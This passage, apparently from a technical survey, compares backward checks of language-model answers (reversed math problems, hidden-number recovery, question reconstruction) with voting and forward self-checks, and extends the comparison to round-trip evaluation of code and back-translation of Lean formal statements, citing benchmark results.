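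When the answers were names or other text, the models did slightly better at writing a question for a given answer than at answering questions, in 31 of 32 comparisons. This task was easier than a backward check, which needs one particular question. Any question with the given answer counted, and many questions have the answer "Vincent van Gogh".

### Outside mathematics

In *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ranaldi and Pucci (2025) tested reconstruction on multiple-choice questions about common sense, physical situations and medicine, and on mathematics problems. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several open models of that generation. In one version, a program hid a single word, usually a noun, and the model had to recover it from the answer and the rest of the question.

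On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 chose the right answer 93.5% of the time but recovered the hidden word only 67.9% of the time. Rewording the task and letting the model revise its reply raised the recovery rate to 82.6%. Only the exact word counted as correct, so "doctor" in place of "physician" would probably have been marked wrong.

The gap was smaller for multiple-choice questions than for mathematics. Ranaldi and Pucci suggest that the answer options, which stayed in view, provided helpful extra context. But a model that finds the missing word in the options is not using the candidate answer, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that verification works better on these questions.

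They also hid the entire question and scored the model's reconstruction for similarity to the original, with 100 as a perfect match. On MedQA, GPT-4 scored 62.8 when working from a plain answer and 90.2 when working from a step-by-step solution, which often contains parts of the question. On GSM8K, it scored 94.3 from its own solutions and between 76 and 91 from those of other models. The lower scores aren't necessarily failures, because weaker models make more mistakes and a question reconstructed from a wrong solution should differ from the original.

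### ReverseMath: the same problem in both directions

None of these tests shows clearly whether reversed problems are hard because of their direction or their awkward wording. The ReverseMath problems of Zhao and colleagues come closer to separating the two, because each original problem has a reversed partner that reads naturally. The cafeteria problem might become "A cafeteria used 20 apples for lunch and bought 6 more. It now has 9. How many did it have at first?" Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrote the problems and then tried to solve the new versions. The program removed problems that leaked the answer or had several answers, and kept the rest only if Gemini's solution equaled the hidden number.

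The filter probably makes the reversed problems a little easier than choosing numbers at random would. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may throw out a valid problem because Gemini 3 Flash couldn't solve it.

They tested 20 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, sampling ten replies to each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct replies to the original problems, then to the reversed ones. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, and AgentCoMa mixes arithmetic with common sense. R1-Distill is a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

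| Test | Average of 20 models | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 27B | R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.0 → 77.0 | 48.1 → 37.9 | 95.0 → 96.1 | 96.6 → 96.5 |
| MGSM | 61.9 → 61.1 | 29.4 → 21.3 | 88.6 → 90.4 | 84.2 → 87.4 |
| MATH-500 | 55.7 → 55.9 | 30.7 → 30.4 | 79.0 → 75.5 | 69.0 → 74.2 |
| AgentCoMa | 43.7 → 38.8 | 11.0 → 16.2 | 59.8 → 56.1 | 75.0 → 60.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.9 → 18.3 | 1.8 → 4.3 | 25.0 → 26.8 | 56.8 → 37.5 |
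| AIME 2025 | 14.1 → 22.7 | 0.0 → 13.2 | 16.4 → 43.6 | 41.8 → 28.9 |

On GSM8K, the four models that solved fewer than 60% of the original problems scored 9 to 15 points lower on the reversed versions. The other 16 changed by about 5 points at most, and some improved, so there was no general collapse like the one in 2023.

The results for AIME 2025 are strange because 14 of the 20 models did better on the reversed problems than on the originals. Llama 3.2 3B solved none of the originals but got 13% of the reversed ones right. Zhao and colleagues point to the low starting scores and the small number of problems (28), but with so many models improving, luck in sampling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Guessing may also have raised the reversed scores. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while the numbers in the questions are often small, so a model that always tried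 2 or 3 would sometimes be right. In a backward check, a correct guess of this kind would let a wrong answer pass.

The drops in R1-Distill 32B's AIME scores are also hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues cut replies off at 8,192 tokens, or 4,096 on the other tests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, allowed about 16,000 tokens, and the same model's AIME 2024 replies averaged 10,500. The model also solved 92.6% of MATH-500 in their tests, compared with 69.0% of the sample that Zhao and colleagues used. Some of its failures on reversed problems may therefore be unfinished solutions.

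Averages also hide how often a model solves only one version of a problem. Judging by the majority of replies, Zhao and colleagues found that models solved about 52% of the original MATH-500 problems. In 13.5% of all cases, a model solved the original but failed the reversed version. So about a quarter of the right answers would have failed a backward check, even though the average score hardly changed. In slightly more cases, a model failed the original but solved the reversed version, which doesn't help a check because there is no right answer to verify.

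### Memory or copying?

Zhao and colleagues call it "answer anchoring" when a model answers a reversed problem with the answer to the original. They suspect that the model is recalling the original answer from memory, partly because anchoring was more common on older tests, which models are more likely to have seen in training. It occurred in 2.9% of replies on MATH-500, which dates from 2021, but in 0.4% on AIME 2025 and 0.2% on AgentCoMa, which dates from 2026.

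Two other versions of the GSM8K problems help a little in telling memory from simple copying:

- **The unpolished version** skips the rewriting, so the original question stays in the text, followed by a request for the hidden number. Anchoring rose from 1.4% to 5.7%. The familiar wording may have triggered a memory, or the models may have tried to answer the first question they read.
- **GSM-Symbolic** changes the numbers but keeps the usual direction, so the old answer is no longer given as a fact. Models still produced it in 1.8% of replies. Copying is a less likely explanation here, though some matches between small numbers must be coincidences.

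Zhao and colleagues conclude that reversal increases anchoring compared with GSM-Symbolic, but their figures support this only for the unpolished version. Anchoring explains few of the failures. Among MATH-500 problems that a model solved forward but not in reverse, it gave the original answer in 1.5% of cases, and the rate did not exceed 3.7% on any test. The researchers call the evidence for memorization "suggestive rather than conclusive".

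*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) provides better evidence that memory can override reasoning. It tested eleven leading models on 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating a memorized solution that no longer fitted. The puzzles were altered rather than reversed, so the study supports the general mechanism but not the anchoring rates.

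For a backward check on a well-known benchmark, memory could cause both kinds of error. A model that remembers the answer may output it instead of the hidden number, which would be a false alarm if the candidate is right. A model that remembers the question can fill in the hidden number whatever the candidate is. If it has seen the cafeteria problem often enough, it could supply the 23 even when the candidate is 27, and the wrong answer would pass. ReverseMath can't detect this second effect because it always supplies the correct answer. A direct test would give the models wrong answers and count how often they still recover the original number.

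So a check that works on GSM8K may do better or worse on new problems. FOBAR keeps the original wording and adds its request at the end, much like the unpolished version, so its false alarm rate is probably higher than expected from the scores on rewritten problems.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

Language models now solve reversed grade-school math problems almost as well as the originals. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 54 points lower on reversed GSM8K problems than on the originals. In the ReverseMath test, R1-Distill 32B and Gemma 3 27B scored within about a point of their results on the original problems. The two tests differ in wording and filtering, so the improvement isn't all due to better models. Still, a single check with either of these models would reject about 4% of correct answers to problems like these, compared with 61% for GPT-4 in the earlier test.

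Liu and colleagues built a separate set of 300 backward problems from harder mathematics. R1-Distill 32B solved 91.3% and Qwen3-14B, another reasoning model, solved 90.3%, compared with 30.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Training to reason at length seems to matter more than size, since an R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 75.3%.

Only a third of these problems swap a condition with the answer. In another third, the model must work out what would have to be true for an intermediate result to hold, and in the rest it must find a mistake in a solution. The scores show that these models are good at such tasks, but there are no matching forward problems to test whether they are equally good in both directions.

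Liu and colleagues also selected 171 problems from existing tests that are easier to solve by working backward. Qwen3-14B solved 92.4% of those from GSM8K, compared with 96.4% of GSM8K as a whole. GPT-5 did better than the smaller open models but still got some of the 171 wrong. The larger commercial models missed possible cases, relied on unchecked assumptions, or ignored limits stated in the problem, but they made no obvious calculation mistakes. A model could easily make mistakes like these both when solving a problem and when checking it backward, so a wrong answer might pass even when the checker's arithmetic is perfect.

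## Do backward checks catch errors that forward checks miss?

Backward checks find some errors that survive a vote, but the measured gains are small and mostly come from outdated models. The experiments on Self-Verification, FOBAR, RCoT and ProCo all used models from early 2024 or before, and they mostly used easy tests such as GSM8K, where GPT-4 solved 93% of the problems without any check. These results are now mainly useful for showing which kinds of error each check can find.

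The results also depend heavily on what backward checks are compared with. Nearly any check looks good next to a single unchecked solution, because checking gives the model more computation. A fairer comparison is with another check that uses about as much computation.

### Self-Verification against a vote

Weng and colleagues tested Self-Verification on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. Self-Verification raised accuracy on GSM8K to 65.1%, from 60.8% with one solution per question. But a plain vote got 78.0%, and using the backward check to choose between the vote's top two answers added only 0.32 points, or about four questions. On seven other tests, the check added between 0 and 0.39 points to the vote's accuracy.

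They also looked at the 601 GSM8K questions for which the model's five samples included both right and wrong answers. The backward check picked the right answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the model's single most likely solution and 35.7% for a random choice among the candidates. (The last figure is slightly too low because it divides 1 by the average number of candidates. If half the questions had two candidates and half had four, this method would give 33.3%, but the true chance would be 37.5%.) They don't report how often a vote would have been right on these questions, which is the figure we most want.

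The gain from backward checking on GSM8K shrank from 4.3 to 0.9 points when the model wrote its solutions as short programs and a computer did the arithmetic. We would expect this if the check had mostly been catching calculation mistakes, but accuracy before the check was also higher with programs, at 72.0%, which left fewer errors to catch.

The check hardly helped a weaker model, code-davinci-001, whose accuracy on GSM8K went from 13.8% to 13.9%. A model that can't solve the problems forward probably can't solve them in reverse either.

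### FOBAR and the failures of voting

Jiang and colleagues reran Self-Verification on newer models and compared it with a vote and with FOBAR. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six arithmetic tests. "Matches only" is FOBAR without the forward vote, so it picks the candidate that recovers the most hidden numbers.

| Model | One solution | Vote | Self-Verification | Matches only | FOBAR |
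|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 76.6 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.7 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.4 |

Self-Verification did worse than the vote on all three models, although in the original paper it never made the vote worse. This result calls for some caution because Jiang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. But their "matches only" version also hides numbers, and it did slightly better than the vote. This suggests that Self-Verification's rewriting step may have caused the poor result, rather than hiding numbers.

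FOBAR's lead over majority voting falls from 2.1 points on the weakest model to 0.3 on GPT-4. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, the lead is about eight questions out of 1,319. Each experiment ran only once because of the cost, so the GPT-4 result could be luck.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo and a prompt containing longer worked examples, the vote got 505 of about 4,100 questions wrong. For 211 of these, none of the samples had the right answer. Choosing a different sampled answer could have corrected the other 294, and FOBAR reduced that number to 240.

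The difference of 54 is a net figure, because FOBAR can also reject an answer that the vote got right. This happened at least once on SingleEq, a set of simple problems, where repairable failures rose from 14 to 15. Most of the net repairs (35) came from SVAMP, where problems usually need one step. FOBAR removed 38% of the repairable failures on SVAMP, compared with 11% on GSM8K. The check seems to work best when the reversed problem is easy, which is also when a model needs the least help.

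Fixing the other 211 would require new answers. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a system that uses the findings of a forward check to write more candidates, then chooses again. On programming problems where all five initial candidates were wrong, it found a correct solution 15.4% of the time with a Gemma model and 3.3% with a Qwen model. Across 16 combinations of model and test, it did better than choosing from the original candidates in nine and worse in three.

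### Was the comparison with voting fair?

FOBAR ran the model many more times than the vote it beat. The vote took 10 runs per question with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. GSM8K questions contain 3.8 numbers on average, so FOBAR would need about 61 backward runs on top of those 10 for a question with two candidate answers.

Jiang and colleagues reply that adding more votes soon stops helping, while FOBAR's accuracy levels off higher. This is a good argument against using the additional runs for more votes.

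Longer worked examples raised text-davinci-003's voting accuracy on GSM8K from 67.9% to 79.1% without any additional runs, whereas adding FOBAR to the ordinary examples raised it only to 70.8%. With the longer examples, FOBAR scored 78.7%, slightly less than voting alone.

Jiang and colleagues also combined their check with a 2023 method in which GPT-3.5-Turbo writes its solution as a series of deductions and can check each one. On GSM8K, this method's accuracy was 87.1% without the step-by-step check and 86.0% with it. Replacing the step-by-step check with the backward check, which uses hidden numbers, gave 87.9%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the backward check worked better than checking each step forward, at least for this model.

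FOBAR's claimed advantage over a trained verifier is less convincing. Jiang and colleagues report a lead of at least 14.8 points on GSM8K, but the verifier chose among solutions from the original GPT-3, while FOBAR chose among solutions from stronger models. Much of the difference could come from the solutions rather than the check.

### Misread questions and wrong calculations

Rebuilding the whole question, as RCoT does, finds a different set of errors. Xue and colleagues collected 100 problems that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and sorted the errors by hand. In 45 cases, the solution left out a condition, added one that wasn't in the question, or answered a different question. RCoT correctly identified the reason in 26 of these. The other 55 errors were mostly mistakes in calculation or logic, and RCoT didn't identify any of them.

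We would expect this, because a wrong calculation leaves the rebuilt question unchanged. RCoT and FOBAR should therefore complement each other. But all 100 problems were ones ChatGPT got wrong, so this test doesn't measure how often RCoT flags a correct solution as wrong.

On GSM8K, RCoT raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.0%. When people wrote the feedback instead, accuracy reached 94.6%. ChatGPT could evidently correct most of its mistakes once someone explained them, so the main obstacle was finding the mistakes.

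Xue and colleagues also compared RCoT with voting at similar compute, measured in tokens instead of runs. The table gives averages over seven arithmetic tests.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| RCoT, one run | 79.4 | 1,831 |
| RCoT, vote over three runs | 84.5 | 5,453 |
| Vote over 30 solutions | 83.5 | 5,615 |

At about 5,500 tokens, RCoT was ahead on six of the seven tests and behind on Date, a set of questions about dates. This is probably the best evidence from the period that a backward check can be worth the tokens it uses, but a one-point lead is only two or three questions in each sample of 256.

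RCoT looks worse than voting when compute is limited. One RCoT run got 79.4%. Ten votes would use about as much compute and would probably come close to 83.5%, since accuracy levels off early as votes are added. So it seems better to start with voting and add RCoT only once more votes have stopped helping.

### ProCo and the cost of false alarms

If the model can't use its answer to recover a hidden condition, ProCo rejects the answer and asks the model to try again. Wu and colleagues compared ProCo with Self-Correct, a forward check that tells the model to review its answer, find mistakes and improve it. The table gives percentages of correct answers. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, MATH contains competition problems, and Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain factual questions.

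| Model and test | One solution | Self-Correct | ProCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, AQuA | 51.3 | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, MATH | 37.9 | 27.6 | 41.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Natural Questions | 40.3 | 40.1 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 97.6 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 61.0 |

These gains are much larger than those of the other methods, but part of the AQuA gain may come from eliminating options. Each question has five options, and after a rejection the prompt includes a hint that the model's first choice is probably wrong. If the hint is right, even a blind guess among the remaining four is correct 25% of the time instead of 20%.

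The two methods repaired wrong answers at similar rates. On GSM8K, Wu and colleagues report that ProCo turned 8.2% of answers from wrong to right and 2.5% from right to wrong, while Self-Correct repaired 7.6% and damaged 9.1%. ProCo's advantage was mainly that it left right answers alone. (These figures don't quite fit the table. If they are shares of all the questions, ProCo's net gain would be 5.7 points, not the 8.5 in the table.)

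A backward check can be useful even if it finds few errors that a forward check would miss. A model told to look for mistakes tends to report some whether or not they exist. A check that requires a specific number gives it less opportunity to report false ones.

Wu and colleagues also found that ProCo beat a vote of only three samples on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA while using fewer tokens. Its lead over a well-designed vote could be small, because Jiang and colleagues got up to 86.4% on GSM8K from a ten-sample vote with GPT-3.5-Turbo, close to ProCo's 87.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Jiang and colleagues used a different prompt and perhaps a different version of the model.

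### Would any second look help as much?

RCoT and ProCo both have the model solve the problem again, so their gains might come from the second attempt rather than the backward check. Xue and colleagues tested this by removing parts of RCoT's feedback. The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in percent.

| Second look | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 51.3 | 76.7 |
| Tell the model to double-check every answer | 79.3 | 42.7 | 77.6 |
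| Tell it that an answer is wrong if RCoT finds a difference | 80.0 | 52.3 | 78.9 |
| Also tell it what the difference is | 82.0 | 55.5 | 79.6 |

Telling the model to double-check every answer barely changed accuracy on GSM8K and lowered it by 8.6 points on AQuA. Having the model recheck only the answers that RCoT had flagged worked better, and telling it how the reconstructed question differed from the original worked better still. So a general instruction to double-check doesn't explain RCoT's gains.

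Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, gave models a guess along with each question and told them to check the guess before solving the problem. The guess didn't need to be good. It was 1 for every mathematics problem and a random option for multiple-choice questions.

They illustrate the method, which they call Verification-First, with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People often answer that the ball costs 10 cents. If the model first tests a guess that the ball costs $1, it works out that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. The guess is wrong, but testing it makes the model write down how the two prices are related, and it can then work out that the ball costs 5 cents.

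The table shows accuracy without and then with the guess, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.6 → 74.5 | 47.4 → 56.2 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 → 88.6 | 45.6 → 52.6 | 27.1 → 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.9 → 95.8 | 75.6 → 78.8 | 42.4 → 44.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not reported | Not reported | 43.4 → 48.0 |

The replies were 46% longer on GSM8K and 22% longer on GPQA Diamond, so some of the improvement may come from more computation. But the gains match or exceed many reported for backward checks, and the method needs only one run. Changing the guess from 1 to 2025 made little difference. Supplying the correct answer as the guess helped much more, so a good candidate does add information.

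Verification-First also seems to help newer models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 94.9% on GPQA Diamond with it, which Wu and Yao describe as about 30% fewer errors. The test has only 198 questions, so the difference is about four questions.

Wu and Yao prove that checking a guess first can't make a correct answer less likely, but the proof assumes that the check brings up a neglected condition and that the model then respects it. This doesn't always happen with real models. In one of their examples, a model correctly rejected the guess of 1 but then multiplied by the three eggs in an omelet twice, and answered 21 dozen instead of 7. Models, especially smaller ones, also got some problems wrong with the guess that they had solved without it.

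This makes ProCo's gains harder to interpret. After rejecting an answer, ProCo tells the model that the answer is probably not, say, 19. That hint is rather like a guess to test, so it might help even if ProCo rejected answers at random. But the hint couldn't explain why ProCo changes so few right answers to wrong ones, because that depends on the check accepting most right answers.

This objection largely doesn't apply to Self-Verification and FOBAR, because they never solve the problem again, and extra model runs alone wouldn't favor the right answer. A better control for these methods is another way of judging the same candidate answers. Weng and colleagues made this comparison on arithmetic tests and found that recovering a hidden number generally worked better than having the model judge the conditions true or false.

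Wu and Yao's other results suggest one reason why backward checks can work. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.1% in one attempt. It solved 85.9% when it could revise its work with its earlier reasoning in view, and 90.2% when it saw only its earlier answer and checked that before solving the problem again. Seeing its old reasoning seems to make the model repeat its mistakes. A backward check that hides a number also leaves out the old reasoning, but a forward check could leave it out too.

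### Forward and backward checks on newer models

Zou and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison of forward and backward checks. They tested DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models in seven settings, some with extended reasoning turned on, on 170 competition problems. This produced 1,190 solutions, 543 right and 647 wrong. Their backward check hides nothing, so the results are only indirect evidence about methods that reconstruct hidden information. Their forward check follows the solution step by step and also tests whether it answers the whole question. All three versions had the same limit on rounds of checking and revision.

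| Check | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers damaged | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 119 | 15 | 54.4 |
| Forward only | 210 | 22 | 61.4 |
| Both | 261 | 22 | 65.7 |

The forward check corrected many more errors. Adding the backward check corrected another 51 without damaging any more right answers overall, so the backward check caught errors that more rounds of forward checking didn't.

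Much of the forward check's lead comes from one model, GPT-5.4 Mini without extended reasoning. Forward checking raised its accuracy from 22.9% to 70.6%, while backward checking raised it only to 29.4%. In the other six settings, the two checks were nearly equal, with net gains of about 93 answers for the backward check and 107 for the forward check. Using both together raised the net gain to about 158.

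But the strongest solver, DeepSeek-Flash with extended reasoning, gained little from checking. It started at 88.8%, with perfect scores on four of the five tests. Backward checking raised the number of correct answers by one, forward checking lowered it by four, and combining them left it unchanged. A good reasoning model may already have found most of the mistakes that these checks can find.

Part of the gain in the other settings could again come from giving the model another try. Self-Refine, in which a model comments on its own solution and revises it, raised average accuracy by 6.6 points. The backward check raised it by 8.8, but it used algebra software that Self-Refine didn't have. The only voting baseline used three samples, whereas the full system used about 28 runs and 534,000 tokens per problem with DeepSeek-Flash. A vote over many more samples might have done better.

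In the combined system, backward checks produced a net gain of 199 answers and forward checks only 40. But backward checks always ran first and probably corrected many errors that forward checks would also have caught, so these totals don't show that most of the improvement depended on checking backward.

### How good forward self-checking has become

Newer models are also better at reading a solution and judging it, so a backward check now has to outperform this direct judging as well as voting. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested how well models tell valid proofs from flawed ones, using balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of proof equal weight. The smaller open models were at most about 10% behind the leading commercial ones on this measure, but they accepted flawed proofs more often and were less consistent when judging the same proof again.

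The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt lowered GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%, even at high reasoning effort. A backward check might be less sensitive to wording, because a program compares the model's final answer with the hidden number. But the model still has to recover that number, and Deb and colleagues found in 2023 that rephrasing a reversed problem could more than triple a model's accuracy.

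Reasoning models also check their own work without being told to, with remarks such as "let me verify this". *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that most of this self-checking is "fake verification", which looks like a check but has little effect on the final answer.

Training a model to solve problems can make it worse at catching its own errors. Nikazad and Ramanujan trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter model on forward solutions to GSM8K problems. When this version got a problem wrong, its check often confirmed the wrong answer. The untrained version solved fewer problems but found its calculation errors more often. Another version, trained on verdict checks, wrote more detailed checks but didn't get better at solving problems.

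Both findings give some reason to use a check that doesn't rely on the model's opinion of its own work, but they don't show that hiding a number in the question and asking the model to recover it would work better. The main tests of that approach used models that couldn't reason at length, and current models can solve nearly all the easy problems in those tests in a single attempt.

### Which check finds which error

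The table matches each common error with the check most likely to find it. Some matches are based on measurements, and others on a single example or on how the check works.

| Error | Check most likely to find it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation mistake in a few of the samples | A vote | Voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% to 78.0% for Weng and colleagues |
| A calculation mistake in most of the samples | Hiding a number | The problem of three odd numbers from Jiang and colleagues, a single example |
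| An overlooked condition | Rebuilding the question | Found in 5 of 6 cases by Xue and colleagues |
| An invented condition | Rebuilding the question | Found in 16 of 31 cases in the same test |
| An answer to a different question | Rebuilding the question | Found in 5 of 8 cases in the same test |
| An answer that breaks a stated condition | Putting the answer into the conditions | Follows from how the check works; Zou and colleagues corrected 119 of 647 wrong answers this way, but didn't sort them by type |
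| An answer that leaves out a case | A forward check of the whole solution | Follows from how the check works |
| A faulty step that still leads to the right answer | A forward check of each step | Hiding a number tests only the answer |
| A conclusion that the premises don't support | Backward chaining | LAMBADA was right on 98% of puzzle statements with no proof either way |
| A misreading that the checker shares | Possibly a different model | The date problem with "tomorrow"; models from different developers still share many errors |
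| A wrong answer in every sample | None that only chooses among the samples; the model has to try again | 211 of the 505 failures of voting |

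## Can code and formal mathematics be checked by translating back?

A language model usually has to judge whether a reconstructed question written in prose means the same thing as the original. With code and formal mathematics, a computer can do part of this comparison by running a program or checking a proof.

Round trips have a poor reputation in machine translation, where people have used them for much longer. Someone who can't read Portuguese may test a translation program by having it translate its own output back into English. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives three reasons not to trust the result:

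- If the English comes back garbled, the user can't tell which of the two translations went wrong.
- A good result can hide a bad translation. Babelfish, an early online translator, turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless "melharuco para o tat" and then back into a perfect "tit for tat".
- Even two good human translators wouldn't reproduce the original word for word.

Somers had five online systems translate four texts and then translate them back. The BLEU scores for the two directions had a correlation of −0.04. A second measure of word overlap gave a correlation of 0.61, which he still considered too low to be useful. When a system couldn't analyze a sentence, it translated word for word, so translating back recovered most of the original words. Both measures reward matching words even in a garbled sentence, and Somers acknowledged that human judges might have given different results.

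In *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues tested round trips again with modern neural systems and found that they do allow accurate evaluation. They attribute the earlier failure to older systems copying words. So a round trip seems to be informative only if the system can't simply copy the original text.

### Describing a program and writing it again

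Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, applied the idea to code. A model reads a few lines of a program and describes them in at most 128 characters. The software replaces those lines with the description, and the model writes new code to match it. The software then runs the project's existing tests on the result. The description is the candidate answer, and the original code is the target of the reconstruction.

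For a piece of code x, the score is

RTC(x) = (1 / (N_f × N_b)) Σ_y Σ_x̂ sim(x̂, x)

N_f is the number of descriptions y, and N_b is the number of new versions x̂ written from each one. In these experiments, sim is 1 if the new version passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Allamanis and colleagues used three descriptions and one new version per description.

In one example, a function goes through a list and passes on only the items it hasn't seen recently. The task was to describe the lines that update its counts once the window of recent items is full. Of the three descriptions, the first left out the condition that the window must be full, and the third was wrong. The second led to code that removed the oldest item from the window, where the original only read it. A full window drops its oldest item automatically, so both programs behaved the same way and the new code passed. The score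 was therefore 1/3. Comparing the two programs as text could easily have rejected this code as well.

The table shows results for five of the seven models tested on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The ordinary score is the percentage of problems the model solves from a description written by a person.

| Model | Ordinary score | Round-trip score | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 30.4 |
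| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 19.6 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 3.7 |
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | −0.2 |

The correlation between ordinary and round-trip scores was 0.96, both across the seven models and on a set of data science problems. Round trips are therefore a good way to rank models without paying people to write new problems. This doesn't show that they reliably distinguish a good description from a bad one, because a correlation between averages is weak evidence about individual cases.

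To measure leakage, the researchers replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting score from the round-trip score to get the lift. Gemini Nano 2 kept 15.2 of its 18.9 points without any description, probably because the function's name and the surrounding code made its purpose obvious. The same control would show which masked numbers in word problems a model can recover without the candidate answer.

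Tests can also miss differences between the original and the new code. Allamanis and colleagues sampled code from open-source projects and threw out any lines they could delete without changing the test results. This removed about 40% of the samples, even though the tests had run all of those lines.

*SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) generates many inputs instead of relying on existing tests, runs the original and the new code on each one, and reports the share of inputs for which the outputs are identical. It also measures how much several new versions differ from one another, which helps identify descriptions that pass because they nearly copy the code. If a description specifies every variable name and data structure, the new versions will all look alike.

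Recovering a whole file is much harder than recovering a few lines. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe 11 files from a mathematics program and then recreate them from the descriptions. On average, the new files passed 32% of the original tests. Only one file, 48 lines long, passed every test in every run, and its description contained 57% more tokens than its code. Files with longer descriptions relative to their code tended to pass a larger share of tests, with a correlation of 0.88. The researchers checked for word-for-word copies of the original files and found none.

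Four of the files failed every test, mostly because the new file contained an error, such as a faulty import, that prevented any test from running. The description might still have been adequate, so Somers's first objection applies to code too. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) addresses this objection by scoring the writing and reading of descriptions separately. Models that read descriptions well also tended to do well on ordinary programming tests, with correlations of 0.93. The correlations for writing descriptions were weaker, between 0.47 and 0.89 across a wider range of tests.

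None of these checks shows that the original code does what its author wanted. If a function has a bug and the description includes it, the new code will have the same bug and the two versions will agree. Checking code against a request requires a round trip that starts with the request. One model writes the code, another describes it, and the description must then be compared with the request, which again means comparing two pieces of prose.

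### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Formal mathematics has the same problem. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, an author states a theorem in exact notation and then proves it. Most authors use definitions from a large shared library called Mathlib. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true as written, but it may not be the theorem the author had in mind.

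*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its edges.) One Lean version leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes the theorem false. Another swaps two phrases, so it requires only that for each point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as at y, rather than a single x that works for every y. That is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements, and it would accept a one-line proof of the second.

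People make such mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote 50 statements by hand and reviewed them carefully. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11, which the researchers confirmed and fixed.

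The most careful human audit of formal statements written by AI is *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026). An agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that passed Lean but not the judges, and a majority of reviewers found 54 to be wrong. So at least 54 of the 227 statements (24%) had a translation that Lean accepted but that meant something else.

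Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-5.2 alone judged the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and it rejected 54 of the well-formed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and classified only four as translation errors. However, Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and the two-stage review missed about one error in six when the researchers tested it against human labels. Nobody checked the accepted translations, so the real number of errors could be higher.

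As translations improve, a larger share of rejections will be false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 10 out of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 9 of those and 99 good ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct. If 300 are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct. The same arithmetic applies to back-translation.

### Reading the formal statement back

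In a back-translation check, one model is given only the Lean statement and translates it into ordinary language, so it can't use the original to fill gaps. A second model compares the translation with the original. For the swapped version of the maximum theorem, an accurate translation would be "for every point, there is some point where the function is at least as large", and the second model should detect the difference.

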